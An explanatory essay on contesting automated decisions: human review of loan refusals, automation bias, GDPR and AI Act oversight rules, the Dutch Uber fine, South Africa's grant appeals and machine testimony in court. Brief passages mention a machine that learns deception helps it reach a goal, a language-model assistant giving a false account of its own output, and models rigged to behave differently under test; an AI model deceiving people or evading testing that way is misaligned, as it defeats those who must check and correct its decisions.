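The bank could instead have the model refer cases it is uncertain about to a person. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns against assuming that automated systems will hand over unusual cases. They often can't assess the limits of their abilities, and even a system that detects high uncertainty may have no mechanism for deferring to a person. The false debt probably would not have made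 the model uncertain, because it looked like any other debt to the model.

A better filter would use the counterfactual test. The bank could rerun each refused application without any debts missing from the applicant's form, and send a reviewer the cases where the result changes. The loan applicant's file would be among them.

### How many wrong refusals remain

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong, and a reviewer with two minutes per case catches a fifth of the errors. He corrects 20 and leaves 80, so the share of refusals that are wrong falls from 10% to about 8.2% (80 of the remaining 980).

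The risk for a refused applicant has therefore hardly changed, but an officer has now signed each of the 80 wrong refusals. When one of those applicants complains, the bank can tell her that an officer has already considered her case. This makes her complaint harder to win, although the officer's agreement is only weak evidence that the refusal was right.

Nobody has measured what twelve minutes would achieve at this imaginary bank. If they raised the proportion of errors caught to four-fifths, the figures would be:

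| | No review | Two minutes each | Twelve minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals corrected | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong refusals left | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Reviewers' time | 0 | 33 hours | 200 hours |

The longer review would take about 167 more hours and correct 60 more refusals, or one for every 2.8 hours of extra work. That seems like little time to spend correcting a mortgage refusal, but a lot for a €10 phone contract.

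A real bank can estimate its own figure by mixing refusals it knows to be wrong into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. It needs a fair number of these refusals to get a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 10 of 50, the best estimate is 20%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 11% to 33%.

### Automation bias

People tend to accept an output because an automated system produced it, which researchers call automation bias. This tendency is a reason to doubt that extra review time alone would raise the catch rate to four-fifths.

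The EDPS cites an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms. For each image, an AI system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. Hiring more experienced reviewers is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself. The experiment was small and tested only radiologists, so a bank can't use it to estimate how often its loan officers will follow a bad score.

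Evidence from real workplaces is often harder to interpret. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using HART, a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's rating. The EDPS treats this as a classic case of automation bias. It could be, but officers who had read the file and agreed with the rating would also follow it frequently. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know what officers did when the rating was wrong.

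### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

The EDPS recommends giving reviewers a confidence level and a clear rationale for each output, and training them in the system's strengths and weaknesses. These suggestions are sensible, but evidence that wrong advice makes people less accurate doesn't show that an explanation would prevent those errors.

Explanations may not help reviewers catch errors. The practitioners Krishna and colleagues tested often trusted an explanation because it matched their intuition, and a reviewer who does this may accept a plausible explanation of a wrong score. In Gema and colleagues' study, reading the chain of thought barely helped a language model detect tailored answers, though people might do better or worse.

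Zhu and colleagues summarise three studies of learning, which are relevant because a reviewer who learns from the system should get better at spotting its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues (2026) designed decision support to improve both people's decisions and their learning, and found that learning improved less consistently than decisions did. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that people performed worse on their own after unrestricted help from AI, but Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that a structured AI tutor helped people learn. Each study covered a particular group and task, so they mainly suggest that the design of the assistance matters. They also suggest that after a year of confirming scores, the loan officer may have become worse at judging a file without one.

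An explanation is most likely to help if it gives the reviewer something to check outside the model. "Debt counted most against this applicant" correctly describes what the model did even if the debts aren't hers, so an officer could find it reasonable and confirm the refusal. "The debts include one of £6,200 that isn't on the applicant's form" gives the officer a reason to contact the applicant.

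The bank could also have him form a view before he sees the score. In one of the AP's examples, a delivery company has an algorithm and an employee assess each customer complaint. The algorithm uses the customer's rating, the employee judges whether the complaint is specific and serious, and the company decides only after both assessments. This takes longer than confirming a recommendation, but the employee does more than react to the algorithm's output.

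### Authority and protection

A reviewer may spot an error and still not correct it. The EDPS notes that reviewers may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. The AP describes an interviewer who thinks a job candidate lacks leadership qualities, but starts to doubt this because an algorithm gave the candidate a 9 based on a cover letter. The interviewer's judgment is harder to explain than a number, and so harder to defend to a manager.

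Lending makes this worse because the bank sees only one kind of mistake. If the officer lends to someone who scored 560 and she stops paying, the loss appears in the accounts with his name beside it. If he confirms a wrong refusal, the applicant goes elsewhere and the bank never learns that she would have repaid. An officer who wants to avoid trouble will therefore confirm every decision.

The bank can reduce the pressure by judging overrides on the reasons recorded at the time. If one in ten applicants at the cut-off defaults, about one in ten good overrides for such applicants will also end in default, and the bank shouldn't treat that as misconduct. It should also re-examine a sample of confirmed refusals, so that confirming a bad score carries some risk too. The bank should ask for a written reason for both overrides and confirmations, because agreeing with the score is easier if only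 overrides need one.

Sometimes the employer doesn't want reviewers to disagree. In another AP example, a firm that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The reviewers may have evidence, understanding and plenty of time, but that instruction prevents them from using these properly.

Oversight bodies can lack authority in the same way. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Without that power, the group could not usefully answer for the grades.

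### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish analysed the "moral crumple zone", in which the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. She named it after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Zhu and colleagues say people can end up taking the blame in this way when they are given responsibility without sufficient control.

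The loan officer is in this position. He didn't choose the model, the cut-off or the workload of 240 cases, and he couldn't have found the false debt in two minutes. But his name is on the refusal, so the bank can blame him for not checking properly.

Critics argue that rules requiring human oversight can make this more common, because they add a person who can take the blame without necessarily improving the decisions. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives the bank a reason to want such a person, since it restricts only fully automated decisions. If a regulator accepted a one-minute confirmation as human involvement, the bank would escape those restrictions and the applicant could lose her right to an explanation. In return, the review would correct 20 of every 1,000 refusals.

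This objection is an argument against sham review. An officer with twelve minutes, the application form and permission to contact the applicant would probably discover that she had never heard of the £6,200 debt. A program could compare the form with the credit file, but somebody would still have to ask her about the debt and judge her answer. Zhu and colleagues also note that not understanding something doesn't necessarily excuse an organisation that was obliged to find out. If the bank gave its officer only two minutes, it should answer for what he missed.

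The reply seems right about errors that show up in evidence the model never had. It is less convincing about discrimination, since a reviewer who sees one file at a time can't tell whether the bank approves fewer people from one group. The burden of proof should lie with the organisation. A bank that relies on its reviewers ought to be able to say what proportion of wrong refusals they catch.

### What the law counts as human involvement

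European guidelines on Article 22, which the AP quotes, require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". A controller can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must consider all the data relevant to the decision. The AP adds that if the reviewer isn't free to judge whether other information matters, the decision may still count as solely automated.

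The AP published its final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the AP also expects reviewers to have adequate AI literacy and expects interfaces to prevent automation bias. The EDPS goes further and suggests that if reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were operating alone. The EDPS presents this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

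According to a document published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, the EU court's SCHUFA ruling applies even if a human makes the final decision.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and deployers have to assign people to do so. According to the National Law Review, the responsible person must be able to understand and critically assess the output and, where appropriate, disregard, override or reverse it. Article 14 also explicitly mentions automation bias. For systems such as credit scoring, it applies from 2 December 2027, even if a human makes every final decision.

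California's regulations are the most concrete. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If the bank's reviewers meet all three conditions, the technology isn't replacing human decision-making, so the rules on automated decisions don't apply.

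The loan officer would probably fail both the second condition of the Californian test and the European test, because he can't have analysed much in a minute. But none of these laws sets a minimum time or override rate, so a regulator has to infer from the records whether the review was genuine.

Australia has protected gig workers from unfair deactivation since 2024, and its workplace tribunal ordered Uber Eats to restore a delivery rider's account. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making* reports that human employees handled his case but did not consider his view and focused on his automated customer rating, which had fallen below 85%. The tribunal called this "illogical and arbitrary".

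### The Dutch fine against Uber

In a much larger European case, the regulator found that no human had taken part. According to TechRepublic's *Uber Fined $966M*, one driver at the centre of the case was Brahim Ben Ali, whose account Uber deactivated in 2019. He gathered testimony from about 170 others. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, helped the drivers seek data about the algorithmic decisions that affected their work.

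In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained on the drivers' behalf to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the AP led the investigation. The complaint had already led to two fines, of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU.

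Reuters reviewed the third decision, which is dated 17 August 2026. The AP announced it four days later and fined Uber €824,990,000. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, compared with a legal maximum of 4%.

The AP found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings and deactivated accounts automatically. Drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to increase the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them, lost access temporarily. Drivers with low ratings lost access temporarily or permanently. Each deactivation significantly affected the driver, who could no longer earn money through Uber. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the breach to "the complete absence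 of human intervention in the decision-making process".

The AP also found that Uber hadn't adequately told drivers about the automated decisions. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) cites Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR as the relevant rules. A driver who doesn't know that software suspended him has little reason to ask for a human reviewer.

Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never made them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber adds in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026) that the AP examined policies the company had dropped years ago, and that its current process includes human reviews and appeals. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*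 (2026) reports that Uber said it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That would imply it once did, but the wording may be the reporter's.

The disagreement about permanent deactivations is factual, and Uber's records ought to settle it. For each driver, they should show not only who reviewed the case but also when, what that person looked at and why they agreed.

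Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says that low ratings led to 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. That figure excludes other years, other reasons for deactivation, and temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which the AP also found unlawful. The complaint represented 171 drivers, though it included other grievances. PPC Land notes that the AP hasn't published the total number of affected drivers. Without that number, it is difficult to judge whether the fine was proportionate.

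Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) confirms that Uber has appealed, so the fine isn't final. IO+ expects the appeal to help define the line between a system that refers a case to a person and one whose recommendation is in practice the decision. The appeal may not do so, because the AP found no human involvement and therefore didn't have to decide how much would have been enough. A court would have to consider that only if Uber showed that its staff had played some part.

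The law may also change. The European Commission's proposed amendments to Article 22 state that a company may make a decision by automated means alone even if a human could have made it. PPC Land observes that this text would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for the drivers, who receive nothing from the fine.

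## Challenging an output through review and appeal

Suppose the bank sends the applicant a proper refusal letter giving her debts as the main reason, and she still thinks it should have lent to her. To contest the refusal, she has to convince someone with authority over it that it was wrong. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that work on algorithmic accountability has confused contestation with explanation, and that a person can have a perfect explanation of a decision but no way to challenge it.

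If a bank's letter refusing a loan gives the applicant's debt ratio as 40%, she knows which figure the bank used. She still needs to ask questions to find out whether the bank calculated the ratio correctly and whether it lent to other people with the same ratio.

### Five ways a challenge can fail

Stewart describes five failures, each with its own remedy. The applicant could run into any of them:

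| Failure | What happens to the applicant | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | The bank writes only that it can't lend to her | A duty to give reasons |
| A reason without evidence | The bank blames her debts, but won't list them or run the model without one of them | Access to her data and a way to test the model |
| Evidence without a forum | She can prove that one debt isn't hers, but the bank doesn't accept appeals | A duty to hear appeals |
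| A forum without standards | A complaints officer hears her, but no rule says what makes a refusal wrong | Published criteria and earlier rulings |
| Standards without a remedy | The officer agrees that the debt isn't hers, but the refusal stands | A duty to correct the decision |

The applicant has to get past all five obstacles, and in his view most regulation deals only with missing reasons. This slightly understates US credit law, which also lets her dispute the debt, though the bank doesn't have to reconsider her application afterwards.

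A lack of standards is easy to overlook because the applicant still gets a hearing. She can argue that she is likely to repay if that is the bank's test for lending, but if the bank's policy is to lend to anyone who scores 620, she can only dispute the score. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people need to know the norms and values behind a system's use as well as how it processes their data. Without knowing those norms and values, the applicant can't tell what she has to prove.

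### Evidence and outcomes in 168 cases

To see whether access to evidence goes with success, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. He counted a case as a success if it ended in a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment or court order for the person complaining, or a regulator's formal finding against the organisation. Full access meant that the complainants obtained the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access usually meant that they had only outputs or overall patterns. Of the 168 cases, 120 had ended:

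| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| Any | 101 | 8 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The six claims that failed despite full access were all against online platforms. He attributes the failures to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post and so can defeat a claim regardless of the evidence.

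The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Complainants with access to evidence succeeded 94% of the time, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. The four complainants who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence all lost.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The 9% is based on 11 cases, and even that count is uncertain, because his comparison of explanations includes 13 resolved cases without access and his full list has 14. Each count includes only one success, so the rate stays between 7% and 9%. But he describes three cases as failing despite access to evidence, while his list records them as having had no access.

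Stewart also classified every case himself. When he reclassified 50 of them two weeks later, he gave the same answer about access in 47. This shows he was consistent, but another researcher might have classified the cases differently.

One of his rules makes the comparison partly circular. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the complainants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if they could make only general ones. People with specific claims tend to have stronger cases, so some of the gap may come from how he classified access.

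He accepts that the gap almost certainly reflects selection as well. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may order disclosure for claims that already look good, and companies settle when the documents look bad. In three of the cases where people lacked evidence, Uber or Lyft drivers lost because their disputes had to go to private arbitration. Better evidence about the algorithm wouldn't have got them into court.

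The survey therefore doesn't show that the losers would have won with more evidence, and he doesn't claim it does. He argues that a claim should fail because the evidence is against it, and that it is unfair that one can now fail because the person never got to see the evidence. That argument is sound whether the true gap is 84 percentage points or 20.

### Letting the affected person run the tests

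Stewart proposes a right he calls counterfactual interrogation. In a counterfactual explanation, the organisation chooses which change to report. Under this right, the affected person chooses the changes and sees what the model returns. It would work as follows:

1. The organisation tells the person that an algorithm played a material part in a decision against her. She has 30 days to ask for access.
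2. It lets her use a test copy of the model version that made the decision. If it hasn't kept that version, whoever hears her appeal presumes in her favour.
3. She submits her own data with something altered, up to 50 times. Each time she gets a score, a margin of uncertainty, and her percentile, which is the percentage of applicants she outranks. She doesn't see the model's weights or training data.
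4. She compares each result with the original. A difference is large enough to appeal on if it moves her across the cut-off, or by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than five points when she is within ten points of the cut-off. At least three smaller differences also count if they fit a known pattern of discrimination, such as age-related words lowering the score.
5. The organisation then has to justify the difference to an independent adjudicator. If it can't, she gets a remedy.

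The alteration should be something that wouldn't affect a legitimate assessment, such as a different way of writing a name. Regulators would draw up standard sets of alterations for each field. These would run automatically and use 10 to 15 of the 50 queries. An organisation couldn't avoid the duty by saying that an employee made the final decision. It would have to keep its logs for three years, compared with the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act.

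His worked example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whom a hiring model rejects with a score of 0.42. The cut-off is 0.60.

| Alteration | New score | Change | Over the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 | +0.29 | Yes |
| "Maria Gonzalez" to "Michael Gordon" | 0.58 | +0.16 | No |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 | +0.22 | Yes |
| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 | +0.27 | Yes |

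The graduation year is the best evidence, because changing it alone reverses the result and the employer has to explain why. That would be hard, since a later graduation date suggests less experience, which should hardly help someone applying for a senior job.

The new name doesn't take her over the cut-off, so she would have to rely on the percentile rule. It also changes both her apparent sex and ethnicity, so she would need another query to separate their effects. The last alteration is the weakest evidence, even though it has the second-largest effect. It replaces older programming tools with newer ones, and an employer that uses the newer ones has a good reason to prefer people who know them. Stewart expects disputes about which alterations leave the meaning unchanged, and leaves the adjudicator to settle them.

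His thresholds may also let almost everyone appeal. By his rough figures, about 40% of alterations shift a person by more than 10 percentile points and about 8% by more than 20. Suppose that Maria runs 15 tests, each with an independent 8% chance of a large shift. The probability of at least one is:

1 − 0.92^15 ≈ 0.71

About 71% of people would have grounds for appeal even under a stricter threshold than the proposed 15 points. Some of them would have found real faults, but the organisation would spend much of its time defending harmless quirks. Counting only alterations that reverse the decision would reduce the number, though changing Maria's name would then no longer count.

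The rules also don't fit the loan applicant's case well. Her best test is to remove the £6,200 debt, which would give her a score of 635. But a lender ought to care about debts, so a legitimate assessment wouldn't ignore this change. The result would prove that the debt decided her refusal, but she would still have to show that it wasn't hers. Stewart wants people to be able to test disputed data, so he would need another rule, perhaps that when removing a disputed entry reverses the decision, the organisation must check the entry before it upholds the refusal.

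### Lying, copying and cheating under test

Companies will object that applicants could use the tests to learn what to lie about. Maria now knows that writing 2011 would get her past the screen. A degree certificate would expose that lie, but nobody can easily check whether "extensive" describes her experience better than "25 years". Stewart replies that civil rights groups have tested American landlords since 1968 by sending them matched pairs of applicants, and that the feared gaming never happened. The comparison slightly favors his case, because a landlord's yes or no reveals less than an exact score. For fraud detection, where learning how to pass is itself the harm, he proposes that licensed representatives run the tests.

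Competitors might also use the tests to copy a model. He calculates that 50 queries explore less than 1% of the possibilities for a typical model with 10 to 50 inputs. This is reassuring if the inputs interact in complicated ways. It is no protection for a model like the bank's, which simply adds up weighted inputs:

| Query | Score | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Her own file: income 30, debt ratio 40, history 4 | 560 | The starting point |
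| Income 31 | 562 | Each £1,000 of income adds 2 |
| Debt ratio 41 | 557 | Each percentage point of debt takes off 3 |
| History 5 | 565 | Each year adds 5 |

Subtracting the three contributions from 560 gives 560 − 60 + 120 − 20 = 600, the constant in the formula. Four queries were therefore enough to copy the whole model, and 50 would be enough to copy a weighted sum with 49 inputs. The bank could make copying much slower by returning only "approved" or "refused". Those answers would be enough to test the false debt, but they would hide an effect like that of Maria's name.

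Stewart also suggests limiting each person to ten queries a month across all their applications, so that people don't apply repeatedly just to run more tests. This seems to be a mistake, because Maria has only 30 days and couldn't complete even the standard set under that limit.

An organisation could also cheat by making the test copy of its model ignore graduation years while the real one still penalises them. Slack and colleagues used a similar method to hide their models' discrimination from explanation software. Stewart would have regulators run surprise tests with unusual alterations and punish cheats as they punish carmakers that rig emissions tests. He would also require logs that record whether test queries are treated differently, but a company willing to rig its model could probably rig its logs.

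Maria can catch an organisation using the wrong version by resubmitting her file unchanged, which should return 0.42. This won't catch a model that recognises altered files and scores them differently. For a scoring model, the cryptographic proofs described earlier would help, because they tie each answer to the model the organisation committed to before the decision. Any rule for spotting tests would then have to be part of the live model, where it would also affect real applicants whose files looked like tests.

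### Why reversal rates don't give the error rate

Few people dispute their credit records or request their personal data. Stewart puts disputes under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act at about 8 million a year among 200 million consumers with credit records, or 4%. Requests for personal data under the GDPR come from two to five people per 1,000 each year. He uses these figures to argue that organisations could afford his proposal. With so few challenges, an organisation also learns little about its mistakes by waiting for complaints.

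Organisations and their critics often cite the share of appeals that succeed as if it measured how many decisions were wrong. Consider two lenders that each refuse 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly:

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| How it hears appeals | An employee considers new evidence | Software reruns the model on the same data |
| People who appeal | 50 | 200 |
| Wrongly refused people among them | 40 | 60 |
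| Refusals reversed | 36 | 2 |
| Reversal rate | 72% | 1% |
| Share of all refusals that were wrong | 10% | 10% |

Lenders A and B make the same number of mistakes, but lender A appears to get most of its decisions wrong, while lender B appears almost perfect. Lender A attracts appeals mainly from people with good evidence and corrects 36 errors, while lender B corrects two at most.

If lender A was right to reverse all 36 refusals, at least 3.6% of its refusals were wrong. To estimate the full error rate, it would have to take a random sample of refusals, including those never appealed, and have someone with access to new evidence decide them again.

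An organisation can also reduce appeals without improving its decisions. Researchers at UCD Smurfit School and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with AI assistance. They told some participants how the AI worked, told others how it had reached its recommendation, and gave the rest no explanation.

UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that explanations raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional confidence in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal, also on a seven-point scale, was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached the recommendation. The researchers found that explanations worked mostly by making people feel that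 the court respected them.

Explaining in general how an AI system works lowered participants' intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as explaining the recommendation itself (0.93), even though a general explanation gives no information about whether a particular ruling was right. The participants had nothing at stake, and people who had lost a real case might care less about the explanation. Even so, if complaints fall after a bank starts sending better letters, the bank shouldn't conclude that its decisions have improved.

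### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa has had a national system much like lender B's. Its Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults with very little income. About 8 million people receive it, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

Software vets applicants by checking their bank accounts and government databases. Gaffley, a legal scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand, explains that the checks could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money received on someone else's behalf. The databases were also outdated and full of errors, so they probably listed some unemployed people as employed.

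The rules made such mistakes hard to correct. The High Court's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes how those rules changed. In August 2021 the government introduced electronic appeals that did not allow new evidence. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and if the bank check and a database disagreed, the bank check prevailed. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. The checks can't explain all of that drop, because the government had also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 a month.

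Suppose a woman's sister sends her R700 towards a funeral. The bank check finds the R700, which is above the later limit of R624, so the agency refuses her. She appeals, but she can't submit a letter from her sister as evidence. According to allAfrica, the High Court found that the appeals process only repeated the same flawed checks.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports their claim that the databases had a 33% error rate that wrongly excluded people, and that 99% of appeals failed. These figures come from one side of the case, but if a third of refusals were wrong, and wrongly refused people were at least as likely to appeal as anyone else, a working appeals process should have reversed about a third of the refusals it reviewed. The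 99% failure rate would then reflect how little could be considered on appeal.

The state conceded in court that appeals were limited to the original application form. In January 2025 Judge Twala called the procedure too narrow and said that appeals should allow further evidence and a fresh decision in each case. Stewart's proposed right to test a model wouldn't have been enough here. Testing could have shown the woman that the deposit caused her refusal, but she already had the evidence she needed and couldn't use it on appeal.

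Twala found several of the regulations unconstitutional and ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit and progressively increase the grant. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The judges asked whether an online system unfairly excludes people without phones, internet access or digital skills.

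The R139 billion is for the whole expansion, so it is a poor guide to the cost of letting people explain a deposit. Still, a government might prefer narrow appeals because it has to pay for every one that succeeds. The campaigners accuse the government of deliberately using administrative barriers to hold spending down, allAfrica reports.

The court reserved its judgment. The Department of Social Development has a policy for longer-term income support ready, but says it can't finalise the policy until the court decides, because it builds on the grant's rules. The government has extended the existing grant until March 2028.

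## Examining an output in court or at a public inquiry

If the loan applicant sues the bank, her lawyer can call the officer who confirmed the refusal and ask what he looked at in that one minute. The lawyer can press him if his answer is vague, but can't question the scoring model this way.

Common-law courts rely heavily on cross-examination. The hearsay rule generally keeps out statements made outside court, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made them. But courts mostly don't apply the rule to what machines output, as Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, showed in 2017.

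Roth's *Machine Testimony* begins with Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom US officers arrested near the Mexican border in 2003 and accused of re-entering the country illegally. He said he had been on the Mexican side. An officer had entered GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a marker just north of the border. The appeal court accepted that a marker placed by hand would have been "classic hearsay", but it treated the program's marker like physical evidence. Roth objects that jurors can inspect physical evidence such as a knife for themselves, whereas the marker is useful to them only if its source is reliable.

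She also rejects the argument that the programmer is the real witness. Whoever wrote the mapping software wasn't at the border and couldn't confirm where the arrest took place. In her view, people and machines share responsibility for such a statement, so a court may need to examine both.

### Errors that machines share with witnesses

Lawyers traditionally worry that a witness may be lying, speaking ambiguously, misremembering or mistaken about what he saw. Roth finds counterparts for all of these except loss of memory:

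| Human witness | Machine | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | Somebody designed it to report something false, or it learned that deception helps it reach a goal | The explanation software hides the fact that the model penalises women |
| Speaks ambiguously | Its output is easy to misread | "High risk" means a 10% chance of default, but the judge assumes 50% |
| Is mistaken about what he saw | Its code, data or assumptions are wrong | The contractor's code turns a blank box into a zero |

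These errors also occur in much simpler devices. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to give misleading emissions readings during pollution tests. A thermometer below an air-conditioning duct can measure the temperature there correctly and still mislead someone who wants to know how warm the room is. A breath tester may register acetone as alcohol if its designers haven't allowed for it.

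Calling a human expert doesn't necessarily expose such errors. Roth warns that an expert who merely passes on a machine's result can create an impression of scrutiny when no one has examined the machine. The bank's analyst could truthfully testify that the model returned 560 without knowing that one of its inputs was wrong.

### Substitutes for cross-examination

Roth doesn't want courts to exclude the output of every complicated machine, since many are more accurate than people. She sets out a range of safeguards for lawmakers to choose from.

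Before the trial, the other side could get access to the program and run it with different assumptions, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical cases to an expert. For example, the applicant's lawyer could run her file without the £6,200 debt. Roth thinks this access might be as important as seeing the source code, the instructions that programmers write.

The other side could also ask for earlier outputs. US prosecutors must hand over certain earlier statements by their witnesses, which the defence can search for contradictions. The equivalent for DNA software would be every run on the same sample, including runs with different settings. If the bank had scored the applicant three times and disclosed only the lowest result, her lawyer would want the other two. At least two US courts have held that computer output isn't a "statement" under the existing disclosure rule, so Roth's proposal would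 require a change in the law.

Source code can reveal errors that a description of the method would not, such as a program wrongly applying a sound formula for interpreting DNA. Roth therefore proposes that courts consult software engineers as well as DNA scientists before accepting such a program. Courts could also require testimony from whoever designed it or entered the data. In English criminal cases, a machine-generated statement that depends on information supplied by a person is inadmissible unless someone proves that the information was accurate. Under a similar rule, the bank in the applicant's case would have to prove that the debt was hers.

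Companies often answer such demands with validation studies, which compare a program's results with known answers. Roth accepts that these are useful but gives two reasons they may not be enough. The first is that tests often use good samples, while investigators use DNA software on damaged mixtures that human analysts can't interpret. The second is that some outputs have no known answer to compare with. A laboratory can check a measured alcohol level against a sample of known strength. But when a program reports that the DNA is a million times more likely if the suspect contributed to it, no laboratory has a sample whose true figure is a million. The tests can show how often the program wrongly links people to a sample, but they are much less informative about whether the reported figure should have been a thousand instead of a million.

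At trial, a lawyer could point out inconsistent outputs or show that the designer had a reason to favour one side. A judge could warn the jury about likely errors or require a second source of evidence. In the New York murder prosecution of Oral Hillary, two DNA programs, TrueAllele and STRmix, gave conflicting results on whether he was a likely contributor to the sample. Roth notes that a rule requiring a second program to produce the same result would have ended the case before trial.

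She also suggests that courts might eventually question machines capable of answering. A language model can now answer questions, but its explanation of its own output can be false, as the benefits assistant's was, so it is only a lead to test.

Edward Cheng and Alex Nunn propose testing the process instead of the person. In Vanderbilt University's *How to cross examine a machine in court* (2019), Cheng argues there is little reason to question an individual laboratory analyst, because "the lab treats every sample the same way". He compares this with a shop receipt, which courts accept without hearing from the cashier. But he thinks courts are too lenient with business records, since the other side has no equivalent of cross-examination for them.

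In her reply, *Beyond Cross-Examination*, Roth welcomes their suggestions for testing processes but rejects the sharp division between processes and people. She thinks jurors need enough context to judge either kind of evidence. Her approach suits the loan case better. Testing the bank's model on thousands of applicants might show that it predicts repayment well, but it wouldn't reveal that this applicant's file contained somebody else's debt.

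### Secret weights and source code

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had a report in which COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, rated him a high risk for reoffending. The company behind COMPAS kept secret how the tool weighted its inputs, so Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of his scores.

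In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the information that went into the scores, because it came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court also held that a judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that the report must warn that the weighting is secret.

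Checking the inputs would have revealed the loan applicant's false debt, but Loomis could not have learned that way whether, for example, COMPAS gave too much weight to his age. The warning doesn't help much, since a judge who knows that the weighting is secret still doesn't know what it is. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and that few answers were available.

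A New Jersey appeals court took a different approach in *State v. Pickett* (2021), where prosecutors used a program called TrueAllele to link a murder defendant to DNA evidence. The court ordered the prosecutors to give the defence's experts access to the source code so that they could challenge the program's reliability before trial. A protective order restricted what the experts could do with the code, which addressed much of the developer's concern about trade secrets.

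Pickett was disputing evidence of his guilt, while Loomis had already pleaded guilty and was being sentenced, when US courts apply looser rules of evidence. But this difference doesn't explain why experts couldn't have examined COMPAS under a similar protective order, and a six-year prison sentence seems serious enough to justify that examination.

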